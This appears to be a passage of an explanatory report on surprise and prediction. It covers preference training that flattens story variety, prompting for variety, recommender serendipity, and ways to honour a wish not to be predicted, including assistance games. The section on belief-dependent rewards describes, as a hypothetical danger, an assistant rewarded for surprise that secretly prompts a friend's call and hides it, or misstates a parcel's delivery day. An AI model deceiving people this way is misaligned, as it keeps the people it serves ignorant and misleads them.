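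*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cut off human stories partway through, had four versions of one model from successive stages of training write the rest, and compared the results with the original endings. In stories from *The New Yorker*, the human writers would stay on a subject for several sentences and then change it abruptly, while the models moved on in more even steps. The unevenness was 8% below the human level in the original model, 15% below after supervised fine-tuning and about 22% below by the end of training. Sentences expressing surprise, curiosity or conflict also became less common, and neutral ones more common.

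These are measurements of the text, and a change of subject isn't necessarily a twist. A story can move from the kitchen to the war without altering what the reader thinks will happen, while a butler's confession can alter it without leaving the subject of the murder.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) comes closer to measuring one reader's surprise, using a language model as the reader. Nik Khah and Bahreini had two families of small models write very short stories, then measured how improbable each word or part of a word was under an unrelated model. Stories from the trained models were 7% to 9% less surprising in one family and about 24% less surprising in the other. Nearly all of the drop came with supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reversed it very slightly.

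They also tested whether training makes a model prefer predictable stories when it acts as a judge. If it did, developers who used such judges could push writers towards increasingly predictable stories. The judges were asked which of two stories was better, and no trained judge's estimated preference for the predictable one had grown by as much as one percentage point.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds because Nik Khah and Bahreini used only ten writing prompts and could not rule out growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Growth that small could matter, since in the coffee example training multiplied the common joke's advantage by 16 even though raters chose it only three points more often than chance.

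Some of the judges failed in a more basic way. When asked which story was "more creative", one trained judge chose a jumble of a story's words over the story itself 87% of the time, so a developer who used it to reward creativity would get nonsense.

### Training models to be surprising

If preference training favours familiar answers, developers can try changing what it rewards. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one method that keeps rare but good answers when selecting training data and another that gives extra weight to unusual ones. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains the original model on more varied creative writing before any reward-based training.

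The most direct attempt to reward surprise is *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), by Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues. They began with pairs of human answers to creative tasks, such as inventing metaphors or thinking of new uses for an object, in which raters had found one answer more creative. Ordinary preference training counts every pair equally. Ismayilzada and colleagues gave each pair a weight that depended on the preferred answer:

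Weight = a × diversity + b × novelty + c × surprise + d × quality

The developer chooses a, b, c and d. Diversity is how far the answer is from other preferred answers to the same prompt. Novelty is how far apart the meanings of the answer's words are, compared with what is usual for that prompt. Surprise is how improbable the text is under another language model, and quality is a reward model's score. If the developer cares only about surprise, a pair whose preferred answer scores 0.9 for surprise counts three times as much as one whose preferred answer scores 0.3.

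The weights can't reverse a rater's choice. If raters preferred the duller of two metaphors, the model still learns to prefer it, but less strongly. The method therefore relies on raters who value originality. Ismayilzada and colleagues had such raters, because the ratings came from tests of creativity.

"Creative Preference Optimization" reports that its models gave more novel, varied and surprising answers than GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, while keeping quality high, and that they did better in both human and automatic evaluations. This is encouraging, but judging an answer creative is different from enjoying a surprise, and most of the tasks called for something much shorter than a story with a plot.

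Improbable text is also a crude stand-in for a good twist, since a sentence in the wrong language would score very highly. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) distinguishes a reader who has no idea how a story will end from one misled into expecting the wrong ending. Misleading the reader produces a stronger surprise but is harder to combine with a coherent plot. The best detective stories manage both because their clues make sense in hindsight, which a reward for unlikely words doesn't measure.

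### Asking for variety

Users may be able to recover some of the variety by changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, is to ask a model for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of for one joke. They argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, and that asking for several with probabilities produces something closer to the range the original model had learned.

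In one example, a model had to write a story beginning "Without a goodbye". With the ordinary request, the model wrote three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. With the new request, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

People confirmed the difference. They rated pairs of outputs from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar.

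| | Ordinary request | Request for several | Request for several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Most of the gain in variety for jokes came from asking for several. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that asking for probabilities helped little on simple questions with many possible answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, a plain request for many answers scored 92.8% for coverage, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized sampling prompt.

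The people in Zhang and colleagues' study rated how different the outputs were, but did not say whether they liked them or found them surprising. An AI judge rated the quality of the poems about the same as before. Reading five jokes at once is also a different experience from hearing one. A chatbot could keep the surprise by writing five, picking one at random and showing only that one.

Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling images. Embeddings of the answers spread out much more, and the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Some of the apparent gain in variety may have been new wording for old ideas.

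Researchers disagree about whether such tricks are enough. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't solve the problem without changing the training, because variety did not return when they stopped a model from reasoning before it answered. That result is little evidence about rewording the request, which restored about two-thirds of the original model's variety in Zhang and colleagues' poem experiment. Jiang and colleagues give a more practical reason for changing the training, that users shouldn't have to know the trick. But the company running a chatbot could reword requests for them.

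### How recommenders measure serendipity

A recommender usually deals with the same person many times, so its designers have more reason to think about what that person already knows. *Limits to Surprise in Recommender Systems* (de Lima and Peres, 2018) quotes a widely used definition of serendipity, which requires that an item is unexpected, that the person likes it, and that they might not have found it without help.

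Whether someone likes a film is fairly easy to measure from ratings. Researchers have measured unexpectedness indirectly, in several ways. Some count a film as unexpected if a very simple recommender wouldn't have suggested it. Others look for films that combine rarely paired subjects, such as ballet and submarines, although such a film would hardly surprise someone who had already seen ten like it. De Lima and Peres prefer to measure how much a film differs from the most similar film the user already knows.

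On this measure, unseen films offer less surprise as the user watches more films. Suppose a woman has seen only a heist film, and the service has two courtroom dramas to offer. The first drama is at a distance of 0.6 from the heist film, the second is at 0.7, and the two dramas are 0.2 apart. Before she watches either drama, their distances from the heist film add up to 1.3. But if she watches the second drama first, she gets 0.7 of surprise from it and only 0.2 from the other, for a total of 0.9. In the opposite order, the total is 0.8.

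When a user watches a film, the remaining films can become closer to something the user knows, but never further away. De Lima and Peres therefore describe surprise as a limited stock that the service uses up. This follows from their definition of surprise and the assumption that the catalogue stays the same, but a service that keeps adding unusual films can replenish the stock. They did not measure whether users felt less surprised over time.

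They tested their measure on film ratings from about 6,000 people. On a scale from 0 (the least surprising list the service could offer) to 1 (the most surprising), an ordinary recommender scored from 0.44 to 0.81, depending on how they described the films and calculated distance. A company could make its service look much more surprising just by changing the formula.

De Lima and Peres also note that this kind of surprise is closer to what psychologists call novelty. A user who has come to expect a strange film every Friday would still count as surprised.

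In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Abbas and Niu (2019) tried to account for differences in how much surprise people want. They start from an old idea in psychology that people enjoy moderate stimulation more than very little or a great deal. Their system first calculates how unusual a book's mix of topics is. If religion and love poetry each appear in 10% of books, they should appear together in 1% by chance. If they appear together in only 0.25%, the combination is four times rarer than expected, and its surprise score is the base-2 logarithm of 4, which is 2.

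The system then lowers the score for readers who have often come across similar books. With one possible setting, seven such books would halve the score from 2 to 1. Finally, it finds the level of surprise each person has chosen most often in the past and moves books near that level up their list.

In a test on Amazon users' histories, the method gave higher ranks to books that people were likely to respond to and rated highly. But it would treat a man who has read 30 naval adventures as cautious and recommend more of them, when he may simply love ships.

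### Does serendipity make users happier?

Only users can say whether a recommendation surprised and pleased them. In *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?* (2019), Li Chen and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 users of a mobile shopping service. People who found a recommendation more serendipitous were more satisfied with it and more inclined to buy the product. The link with satisfaction was stronger among curious people. Users also responded better to an algorithm designed for serendipity than to ones designed for relevance or novelty.

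Serendipity and satisfaction are linked partly by definition, since an item has to be welcome to count as serendipitous. People in a good mood may also give higher ratings on every survey question. The comparison between algorithms is better evidence because it doesn't depend on each person's own idea of serendipity.

Kotkov, Konstan and colleagues got a more mixed result in *Investigating Serendipity in Recommender Systems Based on Real User Feedback* (2018). They asked 475 users of the film site MovieLens about films they had rated, using eight definitions of serendipity. Most kinds of serendipity broadened people's tastes, but one kind of unexpectedness was associated with lower satisfaction. An unexpected film can be one that the user didn't expect to like and then didn't like.

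So serendipity probably does please many users, but making recommendations less expected doesn't reliably please them by itself.

### Gestures and forecasts

None of these experiments tested whether preference training makes unprompted gestures rarer, or whether it makes a system less willing to leave people's choices unpredicted. The usual methods could easily miss both effects. Raters compare answers to requests, so they never compare messages that the system sends unprompted. Clicks are also a poor record of whether people want to avoid being predicted.

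A test of gestures would need conversations that last for weeks. A user might mention on Monday that her father is having an operation on Thursday. Researchers could compare versions of an assistant from before and after preference training to see which ask about him on Friday without a reminder. They would also have to ask her whether she was glad the assistant asked, and whether she would still be glad if she knew the company had trained it to ask.

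## How could a system be told that someone does not want to be predicted?

A shopper can type "stop guessing what I want" into an online grocery's chat box, and a modern chatbot will understand the sentence. But the request leaves open whether the shop's systems should stop making forecasts, make them but not act on them, or just stop mentioning them. Developers would have to settle this in a value specification, a statement in code, data or words of what an AI system should pursue or respect. They could write one in several ways, and a method that protects a surprise party may not protect a friend's phone call.

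### Rewarding a system for what people believe

The most literal method is to make the system's reward depend on beliefs. A planning program's reward normally depends on the state of the world and the program's actions. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues describe a task for which this isn't enough in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*. A robot can locate a hidden object without seeing it, by searching everywhere else. Only the robot's knowledge has changed, so they base the reward on what the robot believes.

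A reward for surprise has to compare a belief before and after an event, which the planning method in *No Compromise in Solution Quality* (2023) allows. The greater difficulty is that an assistant can only estimate what another person expects, whereas a robot can consult its own beliefs.

Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating Belief-Dependent Motivation in Games*, work through a small example. Bob can take $4 or split it evenly with Ann, and he feels guilty if she gets less than she expected. Let α be the probability she gave to his sharing, so that she expected 2α dollars, and let g be how many dollars he would give up to spare her one dollar of disappointment. His payoffs are

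Taking: 4 − g × 2α

Sharing: 2

If g is 1.5, he should share whenever she thought sharing was at least two-thirds likely. But he can't observe that probability, α, so he has to act on a guess. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) describes the same obstacle for AI systems and suggests learning a model of the person to estimate their expectations. A system that respects someone's surprises may therefore have to predict more about them.

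This method works for the surprise party, because an assistant helping the friends would get more reward if the woman expected nothing. It fails for the man whose old friend calls him. His pleasure depends on believing that the friend thought of him, and he would still believe this if the assistant had secretly reminded the friend to call. The assistant therefore has a reason to send the reminder and hide it.

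For the shopper, what matters is what the system itself believes. Developers could penalize the system whenever it is confident about the shopper's next purchase, but it might then make only the estimate they measure less certain, while the rest of the shop's software kept predicting.

The main danger of rewarding a system for surprising people is that it gains by keeping them ignorant. For example, an assistant might tell a woman that her parcel will come on Friday when it expects the parcel on Tuesday.

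An adviser who wants only what is best for a listener can still mislead them. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, study such an adviser when the listener's beliefs directly affect how they feel. In one example, a patient enjoys good news but would rather not hear about an untreatable illness. The doctor can't simply stay silent when the news is bad, because the patient would understand why. Lipnowski and Mathevet conclude that the doctor should sometimes recommend a drastic step, such as never smoking again, to a healthy patient.

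Suppose 20 patients in 100 are ill. If the doctor gives the drastic advice only to them, everyone who hears it knows they are ill. If she also gives it to 20 of the 80 healthy patients, anyone who hears it still has a 50% chance of being well, and the other 60 learn that they are well. This spares the ill patients some distress, but 20 healthy people change their lives for no medical reason. Developers could reduce the danger by forbidding false statements and letting the reward affect only what the assistant says without being asked.

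### Letting people choose how often

Another method is to ask people about a whole policy instead of each thing it produces. The woman who gets pastries at her desk could rate a month at a time, or choose between "one every morning" and "one on about 60% of mornings, never announced". In the earlier example, the second policy was worth 0.36 points a day to her and daily delivery only 0.20. A rating of the month could show this difference because it would include the effect of each pastry on the others, which her ratings of single pastries miss.

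She could similarly say that she would like a surprise party about once every five years. The shopper could choose a first page that is the same for every customer. The man has less control because the policy that matters to him is that of his friend's assistant. Asking his friend to turn off its reminders would raise the subject of ringing, which is a kind of prompt.

This method's weakness is that people have to judge policies they haven't lived with. Someone who rates one month at a time gives only 12 ratings a year, and for the first week or two of each month they still have the expectations they formed the month before.

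Shorter trials introduce a different error. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) points out that people judge an unfinished sequence of actions partly by how they expect it to continue. Someone comparing two unfinished chess games will prefer the position they think is winning, and they may be wrong. After five mornings without a pastry, the woman may give a low rating because she thinks the deliveries have stopped.

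How a policy is described can also affect the answer. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that changing people's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities changed which of its actions they preferred.

### Committing to a random plan

An assistant that plans to send a pastry on 60% of mornings still has to choose which mornings. If it decides afresh each day, it may always find a reason to send one, just as the executioner who was free to change his mind always acted on the first day. It could avoid this by drawing the days at random and then sticking to them.

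Lipnowski and Mathevet assume that their adviser can commit in advance to a message, possibly a random one, for every situation. They say this can be realistic when a regulator sets the rules before anyone knows the facts, or when the law entitles patients to see all their test results, so the doctor can decide only which tests to order.

The second arrangement would also work for a surprise party. An assistant that always answers its owner truthfully can't reveal the date to her if it never learns it, so her friends could have a separate program pick the date at random and tell only them.

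A date chosen at random might fall on the evening of a funeral. The friends can rule out bad dates with little loss of surprise as long as plenty remain. If the woman is sure of a party in the next 30 days, each evening has about a 3% chance. If she also knows that her friends would avoid 20 of those evenings, each of the other 10 has a 10% chance, and the party still raises her belief by 90 percentage points. If only two evenings were suitable, a party on the first would raise it by 50 points, and a party on the second wouldn't raise it at all because she would already be certain of it.

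Randomness doesn't help the man. If an assistant reminds his friend to call on random days, the calls may be more surprising, but they are no more the friend's own idea. Randomness is also a poor solution for the shopper. Showing random products doesn't make the shopper less predictable, and a shopper who flips a coin to choose biscuits avoids being predicted only by no longer making the choice.

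### Limits on inferring, storing, using and revealing

"Don't predict me" can mean four different things. In the shopper's case, they would work like this:

| Limit on | What the shop must not do | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Work out what the shopper will buy | Keep every receipt and work it out later |
| Storage | Keep receipts or forecasts | Forecast from today's clicks, then delete them |
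| Use | Arrange the page or set prices by the forecast | Keep the forecast, which someone might steal |
| Disclosure | Tell anyone the forecast | Act on it without saying so |

A shopper who objects only to being told "we knew you'd pick that" needs a limit on disclosure. One who objects to seeing the predicted basket on the first page needs a limit on use, and one who objects to any prediction being made needs a limit on inference. Limits on storage matter most to people who are changing. If the shop deleted its purchase records after a month, it would soon stop treating a woman who had given up smoking as a smoker.

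In an interview with Lawfare, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz gives a reason to limit what people are told about predictions of them. Telling a student that they will fail, or do brilliantly, is likely to affect how they do. But someone refused a bank loan needs to know about the forecast to challenge it, so people should be able to lift this limit for themselves.

The friends planning the party have to infer things about the woman and use them, and the only harm would come from telling her. The phone call instead requires a limit on use. An assistant may work out that the man would love to hear from his friend, as long as it doesn't then prompt the friend to call.

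Engineers can also protect people by adding random errors to data, a technique called differential privacy. In the slides *Privacy as the Protection of the Incomputable Self*, Hildebrandt (2019) says this reduces the risk of someone identifying individuals in combined data but doesn't solve other problems, such as the manipulation of individuals.

A simple version shows why. Suppose a shopper buys oat biscuits in 90% of weeks, and software flips a quarter of the weekly entries at random before the shop sees them. Over a long period, the record shows oat biscuits in 70% of weeks. No single entry is reliable, but a shop that knows the error rate can calculate

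(0.70 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 0.90

and forecast next week's purchase about as well as before.

All four limits are hard to check, and a limit on inference is the hardest. A chatbot that has read a month of someone's messages may adjust its suggestions without producing a separate forecast that an inspector could find.

### The case for a right against prediction

Some philosophers and lawyers think people need legal protection as well as settings. In *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), a podcast conversation about Véliz's book of the same name, Véliz argues that predictions about people often bring about the predicted outcome. For example, a hiring algorithm might rate an applicant as unemployable. Other companies use much the same algorithm or data, so they reject the applicant too, and the first company concludes that its algorithm was right.

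Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject the same good applicant about once in 400 cases. If they share an algorithm, all five will reject the same 30%, even though no employer has become less accurate.

Véliz sometimes goes further and treats being able to predict what people will do as a sign of manipulation and tyranny, according to Next Big Idea Club's *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*. Her extreme example is a prisoner, whose whereabouts the next day are easy to predict because someone has locked them up. The general claim is too strong, because a barista can predict a regular customer's order without controlling it.

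*Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a review of the book in The Philosopher, also questions the book's claim that statements about the future aren't factual, noting that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. The hiring argument holds despite both objections, because it requires only that employers act on the score.

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt is more concerned with how people become who they are. In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019), an article related to the slides, she argues that people form a sense of themselves through how others address them, with each side guessing what the other expects. For example, a quiet boy may come to see himself differently after his teacher gives him the lead in the school play.

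On this view, a system can always compute a person's behaviour in more than one way, and each way suggests a different identity. People exercise their agency by finding their way among these identities, so a profile that determines what someone sees can reduce that agency even if its inferences are correct. Hildebrandt accepts machine learning but wants the people it affects to help design it and be able to contest the results. The argument explains why someone might object to an accurate forecast, although a trivial forecast, such as one about biscuits, hardly threatens anyone's identity.

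*Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) proposes protecting people from predictions of their personal information that are made without their knowledge or against their will and could lead to unequal treatment. The protection applies even if the predictions are inaccurate. It would cover an online shop that used predictions to charge some customers more, but probably not one that used them only to put biscuits at the top of the page.

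Mühlhoff thinks individual consent can't solve the problem. If a small share of Facebook's users state their sexual orientation, the company has millions of examples it can use to learn to estimate everyone else's. When Mühlhoff wrote, the European Union's data protection law did not restrict anonymous data. Under the prevailing interpretation, a company could satisfy a request to erase someone's data by anonymising it, and could then still train a predictive model on it. Mühlhoff therefore wants society to control the building of such models as well as their use.

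Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, make the narrower proposal that anyone who uses a data-driven rule to make a decision should not assume it fits the person they are deciding about. They should consider how well the rule accounts for that person's circumstances, how uncertain its prediction is, and how much harm the decision could do. When little harm is possible, a cursory check is enough. At the other extreme, no information available at birth could justify confining a baby for life because a model predicted the child would commit murder.

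A decision can violate this right even if nobody can show that the prediction was wrong. If a judge refuses a defendant bail, the defendant can never prove that they would have turned up in court. But the right offers little to someone who doesn't want others to know them well, because taking account of a person's circumstances usually requires more information about them.

The main objection to any general right not to be predicted is that good care and safety depend on prediction. A nurse turns a patient before a bedsore develops, and a driver slows down because a child may run after a ball. Bob can't spare Ann disappointment without guessing what she expects.

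Mühlhoff mentions that Facebook has said it can recognise users who may be suicidal, and also describes it as identifying emotionally vulnerable teenagers to target them with advertisements. Because forecasts about similar distress can lead to help or exploitation, there is good reason to limit how companies use forecasts before limiting whether they make them. Mühlhoff would reply that companies accumulate the power to predict people long before anyone catches them misusing it. Which limit to choose therefore depends largely on whether anyone can check what a company does with its forecasts.

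### Leaving some things to people

An assistant could also stay out of certain matters. It would not suggest that its user ring a friend or draft a letter of condolence unless asked. This is the only one of the five methods that directly protects the phone call. The man can't order his friend to ring spontaneously, but developers can design the friend's assistant not to prompt the call.

Without reminders, people forget. With the invented figures used earlier for the old friend's calls, a man who thinks his friend is equally likely to care or not can expect about two calls a year without reminders and nine with them. Each unprompted call is much better evidence that the friend cares, but a lonely man might still prefer nine calls.

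A sensible compromise is to allow reminders that the giver set up. If the friend puts the anniversary of a death in his diary in January, and the diary reminds him in June, the idea was still his, even though he needed help remembering it. People with poor memories would lose a great deal under a stricter rule.

For the party, the assistant could book a room when the friends ask but let them decide whether to hold the party. For the shopper, it could show an empty search box and wait. Véliz mentions research in which people rated empathy from AI more highly than from humans but still chose humans, which suggests that a system shouldn't take over condolences just because it writes them better.

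### Asking without giving it away

Asking a woman in May whether she would like a party in June makes it harder to surprise her. The damage depends on who else gets asked. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that her friends are planning a party. If friends who are planning one always ask, and friends who aren't planning one ask 5% of the time, the question raises her estimate to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 69%

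Suppose an app asks every user each January whether they are open to surprises, regardless of what their friends are planning. A user who thought there was a 10% chance that her friends were planning a surprise has no reason to change that estimate when she is asked. Consent to surprises therefore works best when it is general and given well in advance.

The same applies to the assistant's answers. If she asks whether anything is happening on Saturday, and the assistant says "I don't discuss surprises" only when there is one, the reply reveals the party. The assistant should give this reply every time she asks, including when her friends have planned nothing.

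General consent is necessarily vague. A woman who agrees to surprises may be thinking of cakes and be horrified by a public marriage proposal. She can list exceptions, such as crowds and work nights, and renew her consent every year, since her tastes may change. She should also be able to withdraw it at any time without hearing what she is cancelling. Her friends would then have to quietly call off any party they had planned, and she might never know what she had turned down.

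Watching what people choose doesn't avoid the problem. Caplin and Leahy (2004) show in *The supply of information by a concerned expert* that when beliefs affect how people feel, an ordinary model based on their choices can't determine how much to tell them. One obstacle is that a doctor who offers a patient the choice of hearing bad news has already revealed that there is some.

Advance consent works less well for gestures. If the man agrees that other people's assistants may remind them to ring him, he knows that any call may be the result of a reminder, so even an unprompted one is weaker evidence that his friend cares. Asking is much less of a problem for the shopper, because a question like "May we forecast what you'll buy?" spoils nothing, however specific it is.

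### Predicting who minds being predicted

Suppose a shopper keeps closing the panel of suggestions, and the system infers that they dislike being predicted. That inference is itself a prediction about them. If the system then hides the panel and stops predicting, it has made one prediction to avoid hundreds, which most people would probably accept. But someone who objects to any prediction can reasonably object to this one.

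The inference might also be wrong. The shopper may have closed the panel because it covered the checkout button. If the system stops making suggestions, it won't collect any evidence that would correct the mistake, so it would do better to ask the shopper whether to stop.

With an explicit opt-out, the shopper states the wish, so the system doesn't have to infer it. But the opt-out comes too late for someone who minds that a forecast exists, unless the shop offers it before making the first one. The shop also has to store at least a record that the shopper opted out.

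Opting out can itself be revealing. Suppose 2% of customers are pregnant, and 30% of them opt out, compared with 10% of everyone else. The chance that a customer who opts out is pregnant is

0.02 × 0.30 / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 5.8%

That is nearly three times the average. A shop that used this to make predictions would be predicting people from their request not to be predicted, so the opt-out must include a ban on using it as evidence.

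An opt-out must also stop the shop from applying its models to the shopper. As Mühlhoff's Facebook example shows, people who withhold their own data remain predictable from other people's. If the opt-out only stops the shop from learning from someone's receipts, the shop can still apply a model trained on everyone else's to that person.

The shop can avoid the difficulty by making no individual forecasts by default. It doesn't need to know what any particular customer thinks about prediction, because it forecasts only those who ask. Someone still has to guess which default suits customers in general, but that guess isn't about any individual. Customers who would enjoy recommendations but never get round to changing the setting will miss out on them.

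An opt-out is probably enough for predictions about biscuits, where little is at stake. For pregnancy, health or sexuality, it is better not to predict by default, because one unwanted forecast can do harm before the person has found the opt-out.

### Do assistance games help?

An assistance game is a model in which a person and an AI system work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The system starts out uncertain and learns about the goal from what the person does. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies this model to an environment with roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

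Uncertainty about what someone wants can make a system more careful. Suppose suggestions are worth 1 point to a shopper who likes them and −2 points to one who doesn't, and an assistant thinks both kinds of shopper are equally likely. Making suggestions without asking would be worth −0.5 points on average, so the assistant holds back. If asking subtracts 0.1 points, then asking first and making suggestions only if the shopper says yes would be worth 0.4 points on average. An assistant that assumed everyone liked suggestions would make them without asking.

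This helps only if the right goal is among those the system considers. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but assume that a utility function is the right way to describe what they want. The pastry example has a narrower version of this problem. If every goal the assistant considers gives each pastry a fixed score, the average over those goals is also fixed. If that average is positive, the assistant will send a pastry every day, however unsure it is about the exact score.

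A shopper who wants to remain unpredictable has a reason to deceive even an AI that is trying to help, and may buy ginger biscuits now and then just to mislead it. This conflicts with a usual assumption about assistance games. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that people have no reason to deceive the AI in such a game, because it is trying to give them what they want.

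The same paper warns that a person and an AI with identical tastes may make different decisions if they hold different beliefs. A surprise party depends on such a difference, because the woman must not know the date even if the assistant does.

Assistance games also treat uncertainty mainly as something to remove. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games in which the person's first action can show the robot exactly what they want. For example, someone who could start with either of two blocks might pick the one that shows which tower they are building. This is ideal for building towers and for finding out which cake the woman likes, but a shopper who doesn't want the shop to know them is asking the assistant to remain uncertain when it could easily find out more.

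Developers could include the wish not to be predicted among the shopper's possible goals by having some of those goals carry a penalty for how much the assistant knows about the shopper. The assistance game would then be a psychological game, because its payoffs would depend on beliefs. Researchers have begun to develop ways to check such games by computer, as in *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024). The assistant would still have to find out whether a particular shopper had this wish. It could ask once, on the first visit, whether the shopper would rather it didn't learn about them, and show anyone who said yes the same first page as everyone else.
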